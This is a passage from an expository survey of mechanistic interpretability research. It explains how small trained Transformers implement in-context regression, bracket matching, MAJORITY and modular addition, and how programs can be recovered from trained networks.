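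Softmax attention and layer normalisation each made the match with gradient descent worse. One softmax head could not reproduce a gradient step, but two heads came closer. When a score $s$ is small, $\exp(s)$ is about $1 + s$, so subtracting one head from the other removes the constant and leaves something close to linear attention. The trained weights showed this cancellation.

Von Oswald and colleagues then put the inputs and outputs in separate tokens, as Akyürek and colleagues had done. A trained two-layer network now matched one gradient step instead of two. Just before the network's loss fell, its first layer became sensitive to the next token, which suggests it had learned to copy each output into the token holding its input. This copying resembles the first layer of an induction head.

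### Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proposed a different account of deep networks. They compared networks with iterative Newton's method, which estimates the inverse of $S = X^\top X$ by repeating

$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM$$

and uses $w = M X^\top y$ as the regression weights. In the earlier example, $S = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $X^\top y = 10$. If $M$ starts at 0.1, $w$ is 1, the same as after one gradient step at rate 0.2. The predictions for the query 3 then improve as follows.

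| Further updates | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Each gradient descent step halves the remaining error, while each Newton step squares the relative error. Gradient descent needs seven more steps to reach 5.977.

Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer softmax Transformers on up to 40 examples with 20 inputs each. They fitted a separate readout to every layer and found the step of Newton's method or gradient descent whose errors were most similar to that layer's. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. When the curvature differed by a factor of 100 between directions, the network still matched 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps.

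They also proved that a Transformer with $k + 8$ layers can run $k$ Newton iterations. But a 12-layer network built this way runs only four, whereas the trained network matched 21. The construction also uses ReLU attention without a causal mask. So it proves that a Transformer of moderate size can run second-order methods, but it can't literally describe the trained network.

Fu and colleagues do not claim that the networks run Newton's method, because another second-order method gave a similar trend. They also report a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can implicitly approximate the matrix inverse and converge as fast as Newton's method. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noticed that the GD++ transformation resembles the first terms of a series for a matrix inverse. The experiments rule out plain gradient descent in these networks but do not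 show which faster method the networks use.

*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a later construction in which two linear-attention layers perform one Newton step for matrix inversion. With added ReLU layers, it approximates second-order methods for logistic regression. For one-dimensional regression, the exact weight is a single division (10/5 in the example), which gradient descent approximates by repeated multiplication and addition. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a linear-attention Transformer that approximates this closed-form answer, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) extends the work to masked attention.

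### The objection about pretrained models

All the trained networks discussed so far learned from regression prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised more broadly that Transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence learn in context by gradient descent, although they expected their results to explain only part of a complex process. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that one can infer little about language models trained on ordinary text from the existence of weights that implement gradient descent.

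Shen and colleagues argue that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion parameters, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in $W_K$ and $W_Q$ zero, while the real matrices are much less sparse. This is weak evidence against gradient descent, because rotating the coordinates can remove zeros without changing the model's outputs. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns a two-by-two matrix with a single 1 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere into one whose entries are all 1/2. Shen and colleagues also observed that GPT-J, another language model, kept its ability to learn in context while its weights continued to change during training. This doesn't rule out gradient descent either, because different weights can implement the same algorithm, as the rescalings above show.

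Their evidence about order is stronger. A gradient step on a batch sums contributions from all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. But LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues reordered eight examples of a news classification task. The construction by Akyürek and colleagues processes examples one at a time and could depend on their order. However, the model's predictions varied more with order than those of versions fine-tuned on the examples with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a common variant.

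Shen and colleagues also compared prompting LLaMA-7B with fine-tuning it on the same one to eight examples, using four language datasets. The two methods raised the probabilities of different words, and prompting was usually more accurate, since fine-tuning on so few examples tended to overfit. These results are evidence against the idea that prompting has the same effect as fine-tuning the model. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' account, in which gradient descent updates a small implicit model represented in the activations. Shen and colleagues tested two plausible locations for such a model but could not search every subset of parameters. They acknowledge that the universal equivalence they tested may be too strong, and they leave the question open.

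### What training provably finds

Two results from 2026 prove more about training, though still for simplified networks. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, study classification, where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. Let $z_i = y_i x_i$, and let the loss be the average of $\exp(-\theta \cdot z_i)$, which is large when the weights $\theta$ misclassify examples. Dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives

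$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(-\theta \cdot z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-\theta \cdot z_j)}\, z_i$$

This is exactly a softmax head with query $-\theta$ and with $z_i$ as both keys and values. The softmax normalisation was an obstacle in linear regression, but this update requires it. If $z_1 = (1, 0)$, $z_2 = (0, 2)$ and $\theta$ starts at zero, both examples get weight 1/2, and a step of size 1 gives $\theta = (0.5, 1)$. At the next step the first example gets 82% of the weight, because $\theta$ classifies it with a smaller margin. With suitable weights, $L$ layers perform $L$ such steps exactly.

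Beyond the construction, Zhang and Cao also prove that training can find the weights for one layer. They start the matrices at zero and train the layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, averaging over all possible tasks. They treat $W_K^\top W_Q$ as a single matrix, so training doesn't get stuck with $W_K$ and $W_Q$ both at zero. Throughout training, the weights keep a pattern with only two free numbers, which converge to values that implement normalised gradient descent. This differs from the algorithm the layer was trained to imitate, which it could not have copied exactly because softmax always normalises.

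Applying the trained layer repeatedly gives a deeper network, and Zhang and Cao bound its error on new kinds of data. They have no proof for training all the layers together. In experiments, a network that applied one layer 20 times learned the predicted weight pattern when they trained it from scratch to output the true regression weights.

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, return to linear regression with a network that writes out its successive estimates as a chain of thought. The heavy-ball method adds momentum to gradient descent:

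$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla L(w_t) + \beta_t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

In the earlier example, gradient descent at rate 0.2 moves the weight from 1 to 1.5 and then to 1.75. Momentum with $\beta = 0.5$ adds 0.25, half of the first move, to the second move, so the weight reaches the correct value of 2.

Cai and Cao first train the network to imitate gradient descent, then train it to bring each estimate close to the true weights. They prove that both stages converge and that, in the second half of the chain, each estimate is close to the heavy-ball estimate from one step earlier, even though training includes no heavy-ball examples. The proof covers linear attention, continuous-time training on the loss averaged over all tasks, a special starting pattern and one block of weights fixed at zero. It also needs very large problems. A relative error of 0.01 requires on the order of $\exp(\log^4 100)$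 inputs, or about $10^{195}$, although an error of 0.5 is enough to establish the faster convergence.

The experiments used only 12 or 16 inputs, ordinary random initialisation and no frozen weights, yet the trained networks closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method. Networks trained with only the first stage, or without position encodings, performed like gradient descent. Training with only the second stage was unstable.

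The theorem shows that the trained network's estimates agree with those of the heavy-ball method, but not that the network uses the heavy-ball formula. Cai and Cao prove that, with the best coefficients, the heavy-ball method gives the most accurate estimate among a broad class of methods that use the same number of steps. Any network that came close to that optimum would therefore produce similar estimates. The trained network can also combine all its earlier estimates at each step, whereas the heavy-ball formula uses only the last two.

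## Brackets, majority and modular addition: one task, several solutions

Training one layer of linear attention on regression prompts produced the constructed weights, apart from a rescaling. Transformers can also learn brackets, MAJORITY and modular addition, and researchers have written down weights for each, but the trained networks often look different from these constructions. Whether they really are different depends on what we compare.

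### Brackets with a stack

To read nested brackets, we have to remember which ones are still open. After ( [ ] ( [ ], the open brackets are the round ones at positions 1 and 4, so the only closing bracket that can come next is a round one. Ordinary programs keep track with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket arrives.

In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) built a two-layer Transformer that finds the top of this stack directly. It handles $k$ types of bracket, nested at most $D$ deep.

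The first layer computes each position's depth $d$, the number of brackets still open. A uniform head with a causal mask averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, which gives $d/i$ at position $i$. Layer normalisation then removes the factor $1/i$, as in the MAJORITY construction, and gives a point $u_i$ on a circle at angle $\arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}$. Positions of equal depth share a point, so their dot product is 1, while positions of different depths have a dot product less than $1 - 1/(10D^2)$.

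The second layer selects the position $j$ with the highest score

$$s_{ij} = 20D^2\,(u_i \cdot u_j) + 2\,o_j + \frac{j}{n}$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. Equal depth matters most, then being an opening bracket, then being recent. With $D = 3$, the scores from the last position of our example are as follows.

| Position | Bracket | Depth | Score from position 6 |
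|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 171.7 |
| 2 | [ | 2 | 182.3 |
| 3 | ] | 1 | 170.0 |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 182.7 |
| 5 | [ | 3 | 169.0 |
| 6 | ] | 2 | 181.0 |

Position 4 gets the highest score, and an MLP can then determine which type of bracket to close. This works for every valid string because any opening bracket after the last unmatched one is nested more deeply.

The network's width grows like $\log k$ and its precision like $\log n$. Yao and colleagues also give a construction with $D+1$ layers of hard attention, in which each layer pairs off the innermost remaining brackets. Unlike the first construction, this one solves the task without computing depths.

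Trained networks at first seemed to agree with the two-layer version. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, had reported that learned attention maps were compatible with a stack, and Yao and colleagues offered their construction as an explanation. Yao and colleagues also trained Transformers on strings of up to 700 brackets, with eight types and depth up to 10. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on strings of up to 1,400 brackets when they encoded position as a single number proportional to $i$, as in the construction, but not when they used learned or sinusoidal encodings. That supports their choice of position encoding, though we can't determine from accuracy alone whether the second layer finds the top of the stack.

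### Matching brackets must cancel

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* what all accurate two-layer networks must have in common. They assume that the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The second layer has softmax attention, followed immediately by layer normalisation.

Take an opening bracket $x$ and its partner $\bar{x}$, and let $s(y, x)$ be the attention score of $x$ when the query is the closing bracket $y$. The balance condition is that, for every such pair and any two closing brackets $y$ and $y'$,

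$$s(y, x) - s(y, \bar{x}) = s(y', x) - s(y', \bar{x})$$

So the ratio between the attention weights of two matching brackets can't depend on the query. For example, if an opening bracket always gets twice the weight of its closing bracket, and the closing bracket's value vector is −2 times the opening bracket's, their contributions add up to zero for every query.

The proof that this is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool for showing that a finite automaton cannot recognise a language. The prefixes ( [ ] and [ [ ] need different closing brackets next. If we insert $m$ extra copies of [ ] after the first bracket of each, the correct answers don't change. But if each pair leaves behind a nonzero vector $u$, the sum that reaches layer normalisation becomes $v + mu$, where only $v$ contains information about the first bracket.

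Suppose $v$ is (0, 1) for the round bracket and (0, −1) for the square one, and $u$ is (0.1, 0). After 1,000 pairs, the sums are (100, 1) and (100, −1). Rescaling them to length 1 gives about (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), and more pairs bring them closer together. A continuous MLP must eventually make nearly the same prediction for both, so one prediction will be wrong. Correct predictions at every length therefore require $u = 0$.

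The condition is also sufficient if the first-layer vectors are suitably independent and the MLP is large enough. For networks trained only up to length $N$, Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version, in which a pair's contribution to the sum must shrink like $1/N$ relative to the rest. The exact theorem omits the stabilising constant from layer normalisation. The sufficiency half fails for the standard GPT layer, which adds the residual before normalising.

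Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including uniform attention, where every score is equal. Matching brackets then cancel if we give opening brackets a separate direction for each type and depth, and give each closing bracket the opposite vector to its match. In ( [ ] ( [ ], this leaves only "round at depth 1" and "round at depth 2" in the sum. The MLP reads the deepest entry and predicts a round closing bracket.

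This network gives the same answer as the stack-like one, but it adds up the entire stack, while the stack-like network fetches only the top. The stack-like network's hard selection gives completed pairs no weight, so it doesn't need to cancel them. Wen and colleagues confirmed that uniform attention is enough in practice by training networks with attention fixed to be uniform, which reached more than 99% accuracy.

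### Training on brackets

The enormous range of possible solutions would matter less if training always produced the stack-like one. To test whether it does, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head networks on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and nesting up to 4 deep. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

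Wen and colleagues then compared the attention patterns of 40 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, using the sum of squared differences between attention weights on one 16-bracket string. The average difference was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. If training reliably produced the stack-like pattern, the differences would be close to zero. When they fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, but the patterns changed with the choice of embedding and learning rate, and most were still not stack-like.

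The stack-like attention maps that Ebrahimi and colleagues saw can occur, but we shouldn't expect them from an ordinary training run. Even a clear pattern may be irrelevant to the task. Some networks that Wen and colleagues trained only to copy their input attended mainly to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. The residual connection can copy the input without any attention.

A similar result holds for weights. We can approximate any smaller Transformer by deleting entries from the weights of a large enough random one. Two Transformers produced this way can compute different functions yet share any chosen weight matrix, so inspecting that matrix alone would not distinguish them.

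The trained networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. In networks with the fixed first layer, larger violations of balance went with lower accuracy on these strings. Wen and colleagues then added a penalty during training. It puts a complete nest of brackets, such as [ ], in front of a string $s$ and measures how much the predictions for $s$ change:

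$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(s \mid \text{nest} + s) - T(s) \rVert^2$$

The networks became more balanced and more accurate on long strings. This fits the theory, but the penalty also directly trains a network to ignore completed brackets, which long strings require, so better balance in the second layer may not have caused the improvement. On a second dataset, which included unfinished strings, balance no longer predicted accuracy on long strings, although the penalty still helped.

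### MAJORITY without uniform attention

In a small experiment posted to a web forum in 2026, one person looked for the uniform-attention construction in networks trained on MAJORITY. The networks had one layer, one head and no MLP, and they averaged the head's output over all positions before applying a linear classifier. Each token's vector was a single number, so the attention had only two scores, one for identical bits and one for different bits.

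After training with the Adam optimiser on 11-bit strings, all ten networks classified 301-bit strings with 100% accuracy. Their attention scores were about 0.55 for identical bits and −0.55 for different ones. Since exp(1.1) is about 3, identical bits received about three times as much weight as different ones, whereas the construction gives every bit the same weight.

But the two solutions compute similar results despite their different attention patterns. These scores imply that the vectors for 1 and 0 are negatives of each other, so we can take the values to be +1 and −1. On 1 0 1 1 0, the attention output is (9 − 2)/11 = 0.64 at each 1 and (3 − 6)/9 = −0.33 at each 0. The average over the five positions is about 0.25, compared with 0.2 for uniform attention. For any string, the average depends only on the fraction of 1s, rises with it and is zero at a tie. The trained network therefore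 compares the fraction with one half, on a slightly stretched scale, which explains why it works at length 301.

This is one person's study of ten very small networks, and the result depended on the training method, since plain stochastic gradient descent did no better than chance with the same architecture. Merrill and colleagues and Altabaa and colleagues also trained Transformers that solved MAJORITY on longer strings, which agrees with the experiment's accuracy but is not evidence about its attention weights. The closest contrary evidence is from Weiss and colleagues, whose one-layer sorting networks used nearly uniform attention and apparently counted tokens. A larger network with an MLP might also solve MAJORITY by counting tokens with nearly uniform attention.

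### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo $p$ wraps round after $p-1$, as hours do on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Small networks trained on this task often show grokking, in which accuracy on the training examples becomes perfect long before accuracy on new examples rises.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small Transformers trained in this way. The networks place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, the frequency. They then combine the two inputs using

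$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the corresponding identity for sine. Finally, they give each possible answer $c$ a score, or logit, of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the sum.

One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the margin would be tiny. With $p = 59$ and any single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994. Adding the scores for frequencies 3, 17 and 44 gives a total of 3 for the right answer and only 1.94 for the best wrong one, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency scores much lower at another.

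Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in the networks' weights and activations, and removing the relevant frequencies had the effects expected if the networks used it. During training, the networks first memorised the examples, then gradually formed the circular mechanism, and finally lost the memorised solution. Accuracy on new examples jumped only in this last phase, after the mechanism had been forming for some time.

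Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit weights for the same task. His network is an MLP with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons, each of which squares its input. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) writes out its output for the answer $c$:

$$\frac{2}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \cos(w_m c + \phi_m + \psi_m)\,\big(\cos(w_m a + \phi_m) + \cos(w_m b + \psi_m)\big)^2$$

Here each neuron $m$ has a frequency $w_m$ and two random phases, $\phi_m$ and $\psi_m$. Squaring the bracket produces the product of the two cosines, which contains a cosine of $w_m(a+b) + \phi_m + \psi_m$. Multiplying by the output weight cancels the phases in part of this term, leaving $\cos(w_m(a+b-c))$. Every other term still contains a random phase, so those terms average out to zero over many neurons. If the neurons cover all frequencies equally, the output is about 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others.

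Gromov reports that training with several optimisers, with or without regularisation, yields approximately these weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the comparison to sums of four numbers modulo 11. During training, each neuron's weights became increasingly concentrated on a single frequency, as in the formula. The match is only qualitative, but closer than any Wen and colleagues saw for brackets. Networks also grok products of the form $g_1(a) \cdot g_2(b)$ modulo $p$, but Gromov could not find explicit weights for them.

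### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the Clock and argue that a small change to the architecture leads to a different algorithm. They trained one Transformer with ordinary attention and another with constant attention, which adds up the two inputs. Both learned to add modulo 59 perfectly and placed the numbers on circles.

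The network with constant attention can't multiply its inputs in the attention layer. In the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza, it averages the two points instead:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a clock face, with angles measured from 12, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The numbers 7 and 6 have the same sum, 1 modulo 12, and their midpoint lies at 195°, on the opposite side of the same line through the centre. The line therefore identifies the sum, and doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The MLP can approximate this doubling with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$.

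The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 all fall at the centre, so the network can't tell these sums apart. In general, the logits are

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

and the first factor is close to zero when the inputs are nearly opposite. Several circles with different frequencies compensate for this, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

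Zhong and colleagues tested these predictions. When they kept just one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. That network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts, whereas the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. They also compared how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. The two responses had a cosine similarity of 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

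Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two kinds of network. Networks with more learned attention tended towards the Clock, and wider networks tended towards the Pizza. Most networks, however, fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and the share was 12% or lower with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use mostly unexplained.

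### The argument that the two are one

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by McCracken and colleagues, argues that MLPs and Transformers all learn the same divide-and-conquer algorithm. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers until only one is left, much as the remainders after dividing by 3, 5 and 7 together identify any whole number below 105.

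In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, applied this view directly to the Clock and the Pizza. They start from the observation that the input to a first-layer MLP neuron, before the ReLU, is usually close to

$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \psi)$$

If the phases are equal, we can rewrite this as

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi$$

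All the neurons of one frequency then depend on the inputs only through two numbers, the coordinates of $E_a + E_b$. Over all pairs of inputs, the points $E_a + E_b$ fill a disc, which is the Pizza's representation. If the phases are independent, the neurons depend on four numbers, the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ on their separate circles, and the points form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). Under these assumptions, the circle of angle sums that defines the Clock can't occur at this stage.

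Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined hundreds of trained networks and found that the phases were nearly always equal, with both ordinary and constant attention. The networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza both formed a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a frequency. MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm, and they place the torus in the same family because the disc is a flattened version of it.

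For constant attention, this result follows from the architecture. The two embeddings pass through identical weights before the network adds them, so the phases have to match. Learned attention also produces a disc, which is more surprising and is good evidence that the Clock was the wrong account of what enters the MLP.

Even if the points that reach the MLP form the same disc, the two networks can respond differently to small changes in the embeddings, which is what Zhong and colleagues measured. With learned attention, changing one embedding also changes the attention weights. The disagreement about dependence on $a-b$ is harder to resolve. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this dependence in the hidden neurons of the supposed Clock network, while Zhong and colleagues did not find it in that network's accuracy after isolating a circle. Later steps may compensate for the dependence,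 but how they would do so can't be inferred from a shared shape in one layer.

The definition of "Pizza" also affects the dispute. Zhong and colleagues define it by the pattern in the logits, not by the circuit that produces them, because many circuits would give the same factor in $a-b$. By that definition, two networks with the same disc could fall into different categories.

### What varies between training runs

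Even networks that clearly use circles differ in which frequencies they use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the differences in two-layer networks to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which random variation in the starting weights gives some frequencies an advantage. When $p$ is prime, these differences are superficial in one sense, because renaming every number $a$ as $ka$ modulo $p$ turns a network with frequency $k$ into one with frequency 1, and the renamed numbers still add correctly. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda treat the circle as one case of a more general algorithm that represents the elements of a group, such as rotations or permutations, as matrices and multiplies them. Their networks also varied in which matrix representations they learned.

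The number of neurons a solution uses can also vary. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained MLPs to add modulo 31 and changed only how the learning signal reached the first hidden layer. Normally, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others, and weight decay shrinks the weights of the rest until those neurons contribute almost nothing. In the modified version, each neuron's gradient keeps its direction, but all the gradients have the same length.

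To count the neurons in use, Sager and colleagues take the size $r_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights and compute $(\sum_j r_j)^2 / \sum_j r_j^2$. Four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as two. By this measure, the network with ordinary training used 154 of its 256 neurons and the one with modified training used 254. Their test accuracies were 99.8% and 97.6%, respectively, and both still added angles on circles. Sager and colleagues therefore say that the two networks have the same algorithm but different circuits.

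In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for what stays the same despite such differences. His method collects a layer's activations, measures how the outputs respond to changes in them, and keeps the few directions that are both active and influential. These directions form a core if the network still works when we keep only them and fails when we remove them. A linear map fitted inside the core then describes how the core's state changes from one step to the next.

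Schiffman first trained three one-layer Transformers on sequences of four possible symbols, where each symbol depends only on the one before. Each network had a core of three dimensions out of 64. The cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, at angles of 75° to 90° to one another, but contained nearly the same information. The fitted maps also had nearly the same eigenvalues, the numbers by which a map stretches or rotates its special directions, and these matched the process that generated the data. Eigenvalues are suitable for comparing the networks because rotating a network's coordinates does not change them.

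For addition modulo 53, he fitted a map for adding 1. Its eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle just as the networks grokked, which means the map had become a set of rotations. All three networks added by rotation, but they used different rotations and so had different eigenvalues. This is a looser similarity than in the first experiment.

A network's core can also change after the network has solved the task. With continued weight decay, Schiffman's cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, so spreading the work over more rotations reduces the penalty. If one rotation of size 1 does the job, the penalty is 1, whereas two rotations of size 1/2 that contribute equally do the same job with a penalty of $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$. The number of dimensions that was enough for the task stayed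 stable, while the number that had to be removed to destroy the ability increased greatly.

Schiffman also found a one-dimensional core for subject–verb agreement in each of six pretrained language models. Reversing it made the models prefer plural verbs after singular subjects and singular verbs after plural subjects.

### When do two networks run one algorithm?

No single standard works in all these cases for deciding whether a trained network and a construction use the same solution. Requiring only equal outputs is too weak, because a lookup table would pass. Requiring equal weights is too strict, because rotating the coordinates changes the weights but not the function they compute. Under a standard that requires matching attention patterns, the trained MAJORITY network would count as different from the construction, even though both compare the fraction of 1s with one half.

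It is more useful to choose a specific intervention and check whether it has the same effect on both networks. In the trained MAJORITY network, replacing the learned attention with uniform attention would shrink the result on 1 0 1 1 0 from 0.25 to 0.2 and leave the answer unchanged. The answer would also stay the same on every other string, so we have little reason to say that the two networks use different algorithms.

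The two bracket networks fail this kind of test, so they are different algorithms in a sense that matters to anyone who wants to edit or repair the network. Suppose we erase the second-layer value of the square bracket at position 2 in `( [ ] ( [ ]`. The stack-like network selects position 4, so nothing changes. In the uniform network, the partner at position 3 now has nothing to cancel and leaves a negative entry for a square bracket at depth 2. The MLP reads the last open bracket from that depth, so the prediction could change.

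For modular addition, different interventions reveal different distinctions between trained networks. When only one circle is kept, just one of the two networks that Zhong and colleagues studied fails on nearly opposite inputs. Sager and colleagues trained two kinds of network, and the kind that spreads the work more evenly tolerates the deletion of random neurons better. The more concentrated kind learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting its unused neurons. The description "it adds angles on a circle" is true of both networks in each comparison, but it doesn't predict how they differ.

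## Recovering programs from trained Transformers

In the comparisons so far, researchers first wrote down an algorithm and then looked for it in a trained network. It is also possible to start from the network. Tracr turns a RASP program into weights, and a method that worked in the opposite direction could give us a program that nobody had thought of in advance. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed such a method for small Transformers trained in the ordinary way. (Xinting Huang also led the 2024 work on C-RASP and length generalisation.)

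Researchers wanted programs because a circuit usually applies only to inputs of one length and form. In a network that copies strings, the symbol to copy next could be anywhere, so a circuit would connect the output to every earlier position. A program replaces all those connections with one instruction that works at any length.

### Rewriting the network exactly

The method translates a network into Decompiled RASP, or D-RASP, which keeps RASP's main operations but uses softmax attention. A program starts with two variables. At position $i$, $t_i$ has a 1 in the slot for the current token and 0 in the others, and $p_i$ does the same for the position. The vector that enters the first layer is $x_i = E t_i + P p_i$, where $E$ and $P$ contain the token and position vectors. If we put this into the attention formula, leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$ and writing $M = W_Q^\top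 W_K$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top (E^\top M E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top M P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M P)\, p_j$$

The score is unchanged, but each matrix in brackets is now a table we can read. The first has one entry for every pair of tokens, so if its large entries all lie on the diagonal, the head attends to copies of the current token. Rotating the network's coordinates would change $W_Q$ and $W_K$ but not these tables.

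The head then averages the $t_j$ and the $p_j$ separately, which gives two new variables. With uniform attention, the average of the $t_j$ is a histogram of the tokens so far. Later layers take these variables as additional inputs, and each MLP becomes an arbitrary function of the variables it receives. Finally, an operation called `project` turns each variable into scores for the possible next tokens, and the program adds up the scores.

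Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole vector, so we cannot apply it to $E t_i$ and $P p_i$ separately. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation without changing what the network does. They prove that if this assumption holds exactly, the D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the network.

The program is very long because each head makes an averaged copy of every variable it receives. With four heads per layer, and with each MLP split into a separate function for each input, every layer multiplies the number of variables by 10, so four layers increase the number from 2 to 20,000. Each head also needs a score table for every pair of variables, so the last layer's tables alone take up $4 \times 2{,}000^2$, or 16 million, of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

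### Removing what the output does not need

The method first removes connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. It then expands what is left into separate variables and removes more, and finally does the same for the pairs of variables in each attention score. It never writes out the full program during this process.

Each connection has a gate that training can open or close. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant that is the same at every position, so the connection carries no information. Training penalises open gates and any difference between the outputs of the reduced network and the original. The remaining connections reproduce most of the original network's behaviour.

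The method then tries to replace each table or MLP with a simple operation from a library. For example, `k == q` selects positions whose key matches the query, and `k == q-1` can select the previous position. If no library operation works for a table, the method makes the table sparse with whole-number entries, and a person has to interpret it. In the published programs, library operations replaced 34% of the attention tables, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the MLPs. The number of lines is a poor guide to how simple a program is because one line can contain a large table or a whole MLP.

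The 16,201,616-line program came from a network trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string. Pruning reduced it to three lines, which average the tokens uniformly, use the resulting histogram as scores and apply softmax. This is the MAJORITY construction for a larger alphabet. The network's own attention may not be exactly uniform, because the method deletes an attention table whenever deleting it barely affects the output. This could remove unequal attention like that in the ten tiny MAJORITY networks.

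### A program for brackets

The program for brackets of one type, nested at most four deep, has four lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

At each position, the network has to output which symbols may come next. The first line has an empty list of selectors, so attention is uniform and `a1` contains the shares of start markers, opening brackets and closing brackets so far. The second line is an MLP that allows an opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of start markers. It allows a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the end of the string if the two counts are equal. The last two lines pass these results to the output.

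| String so far | Start marker | Opening | Closing | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | opening, end |
| ( | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | opening, closing |
| ( ( ( ( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | closing |
| ( ( ( | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | opening, closing |
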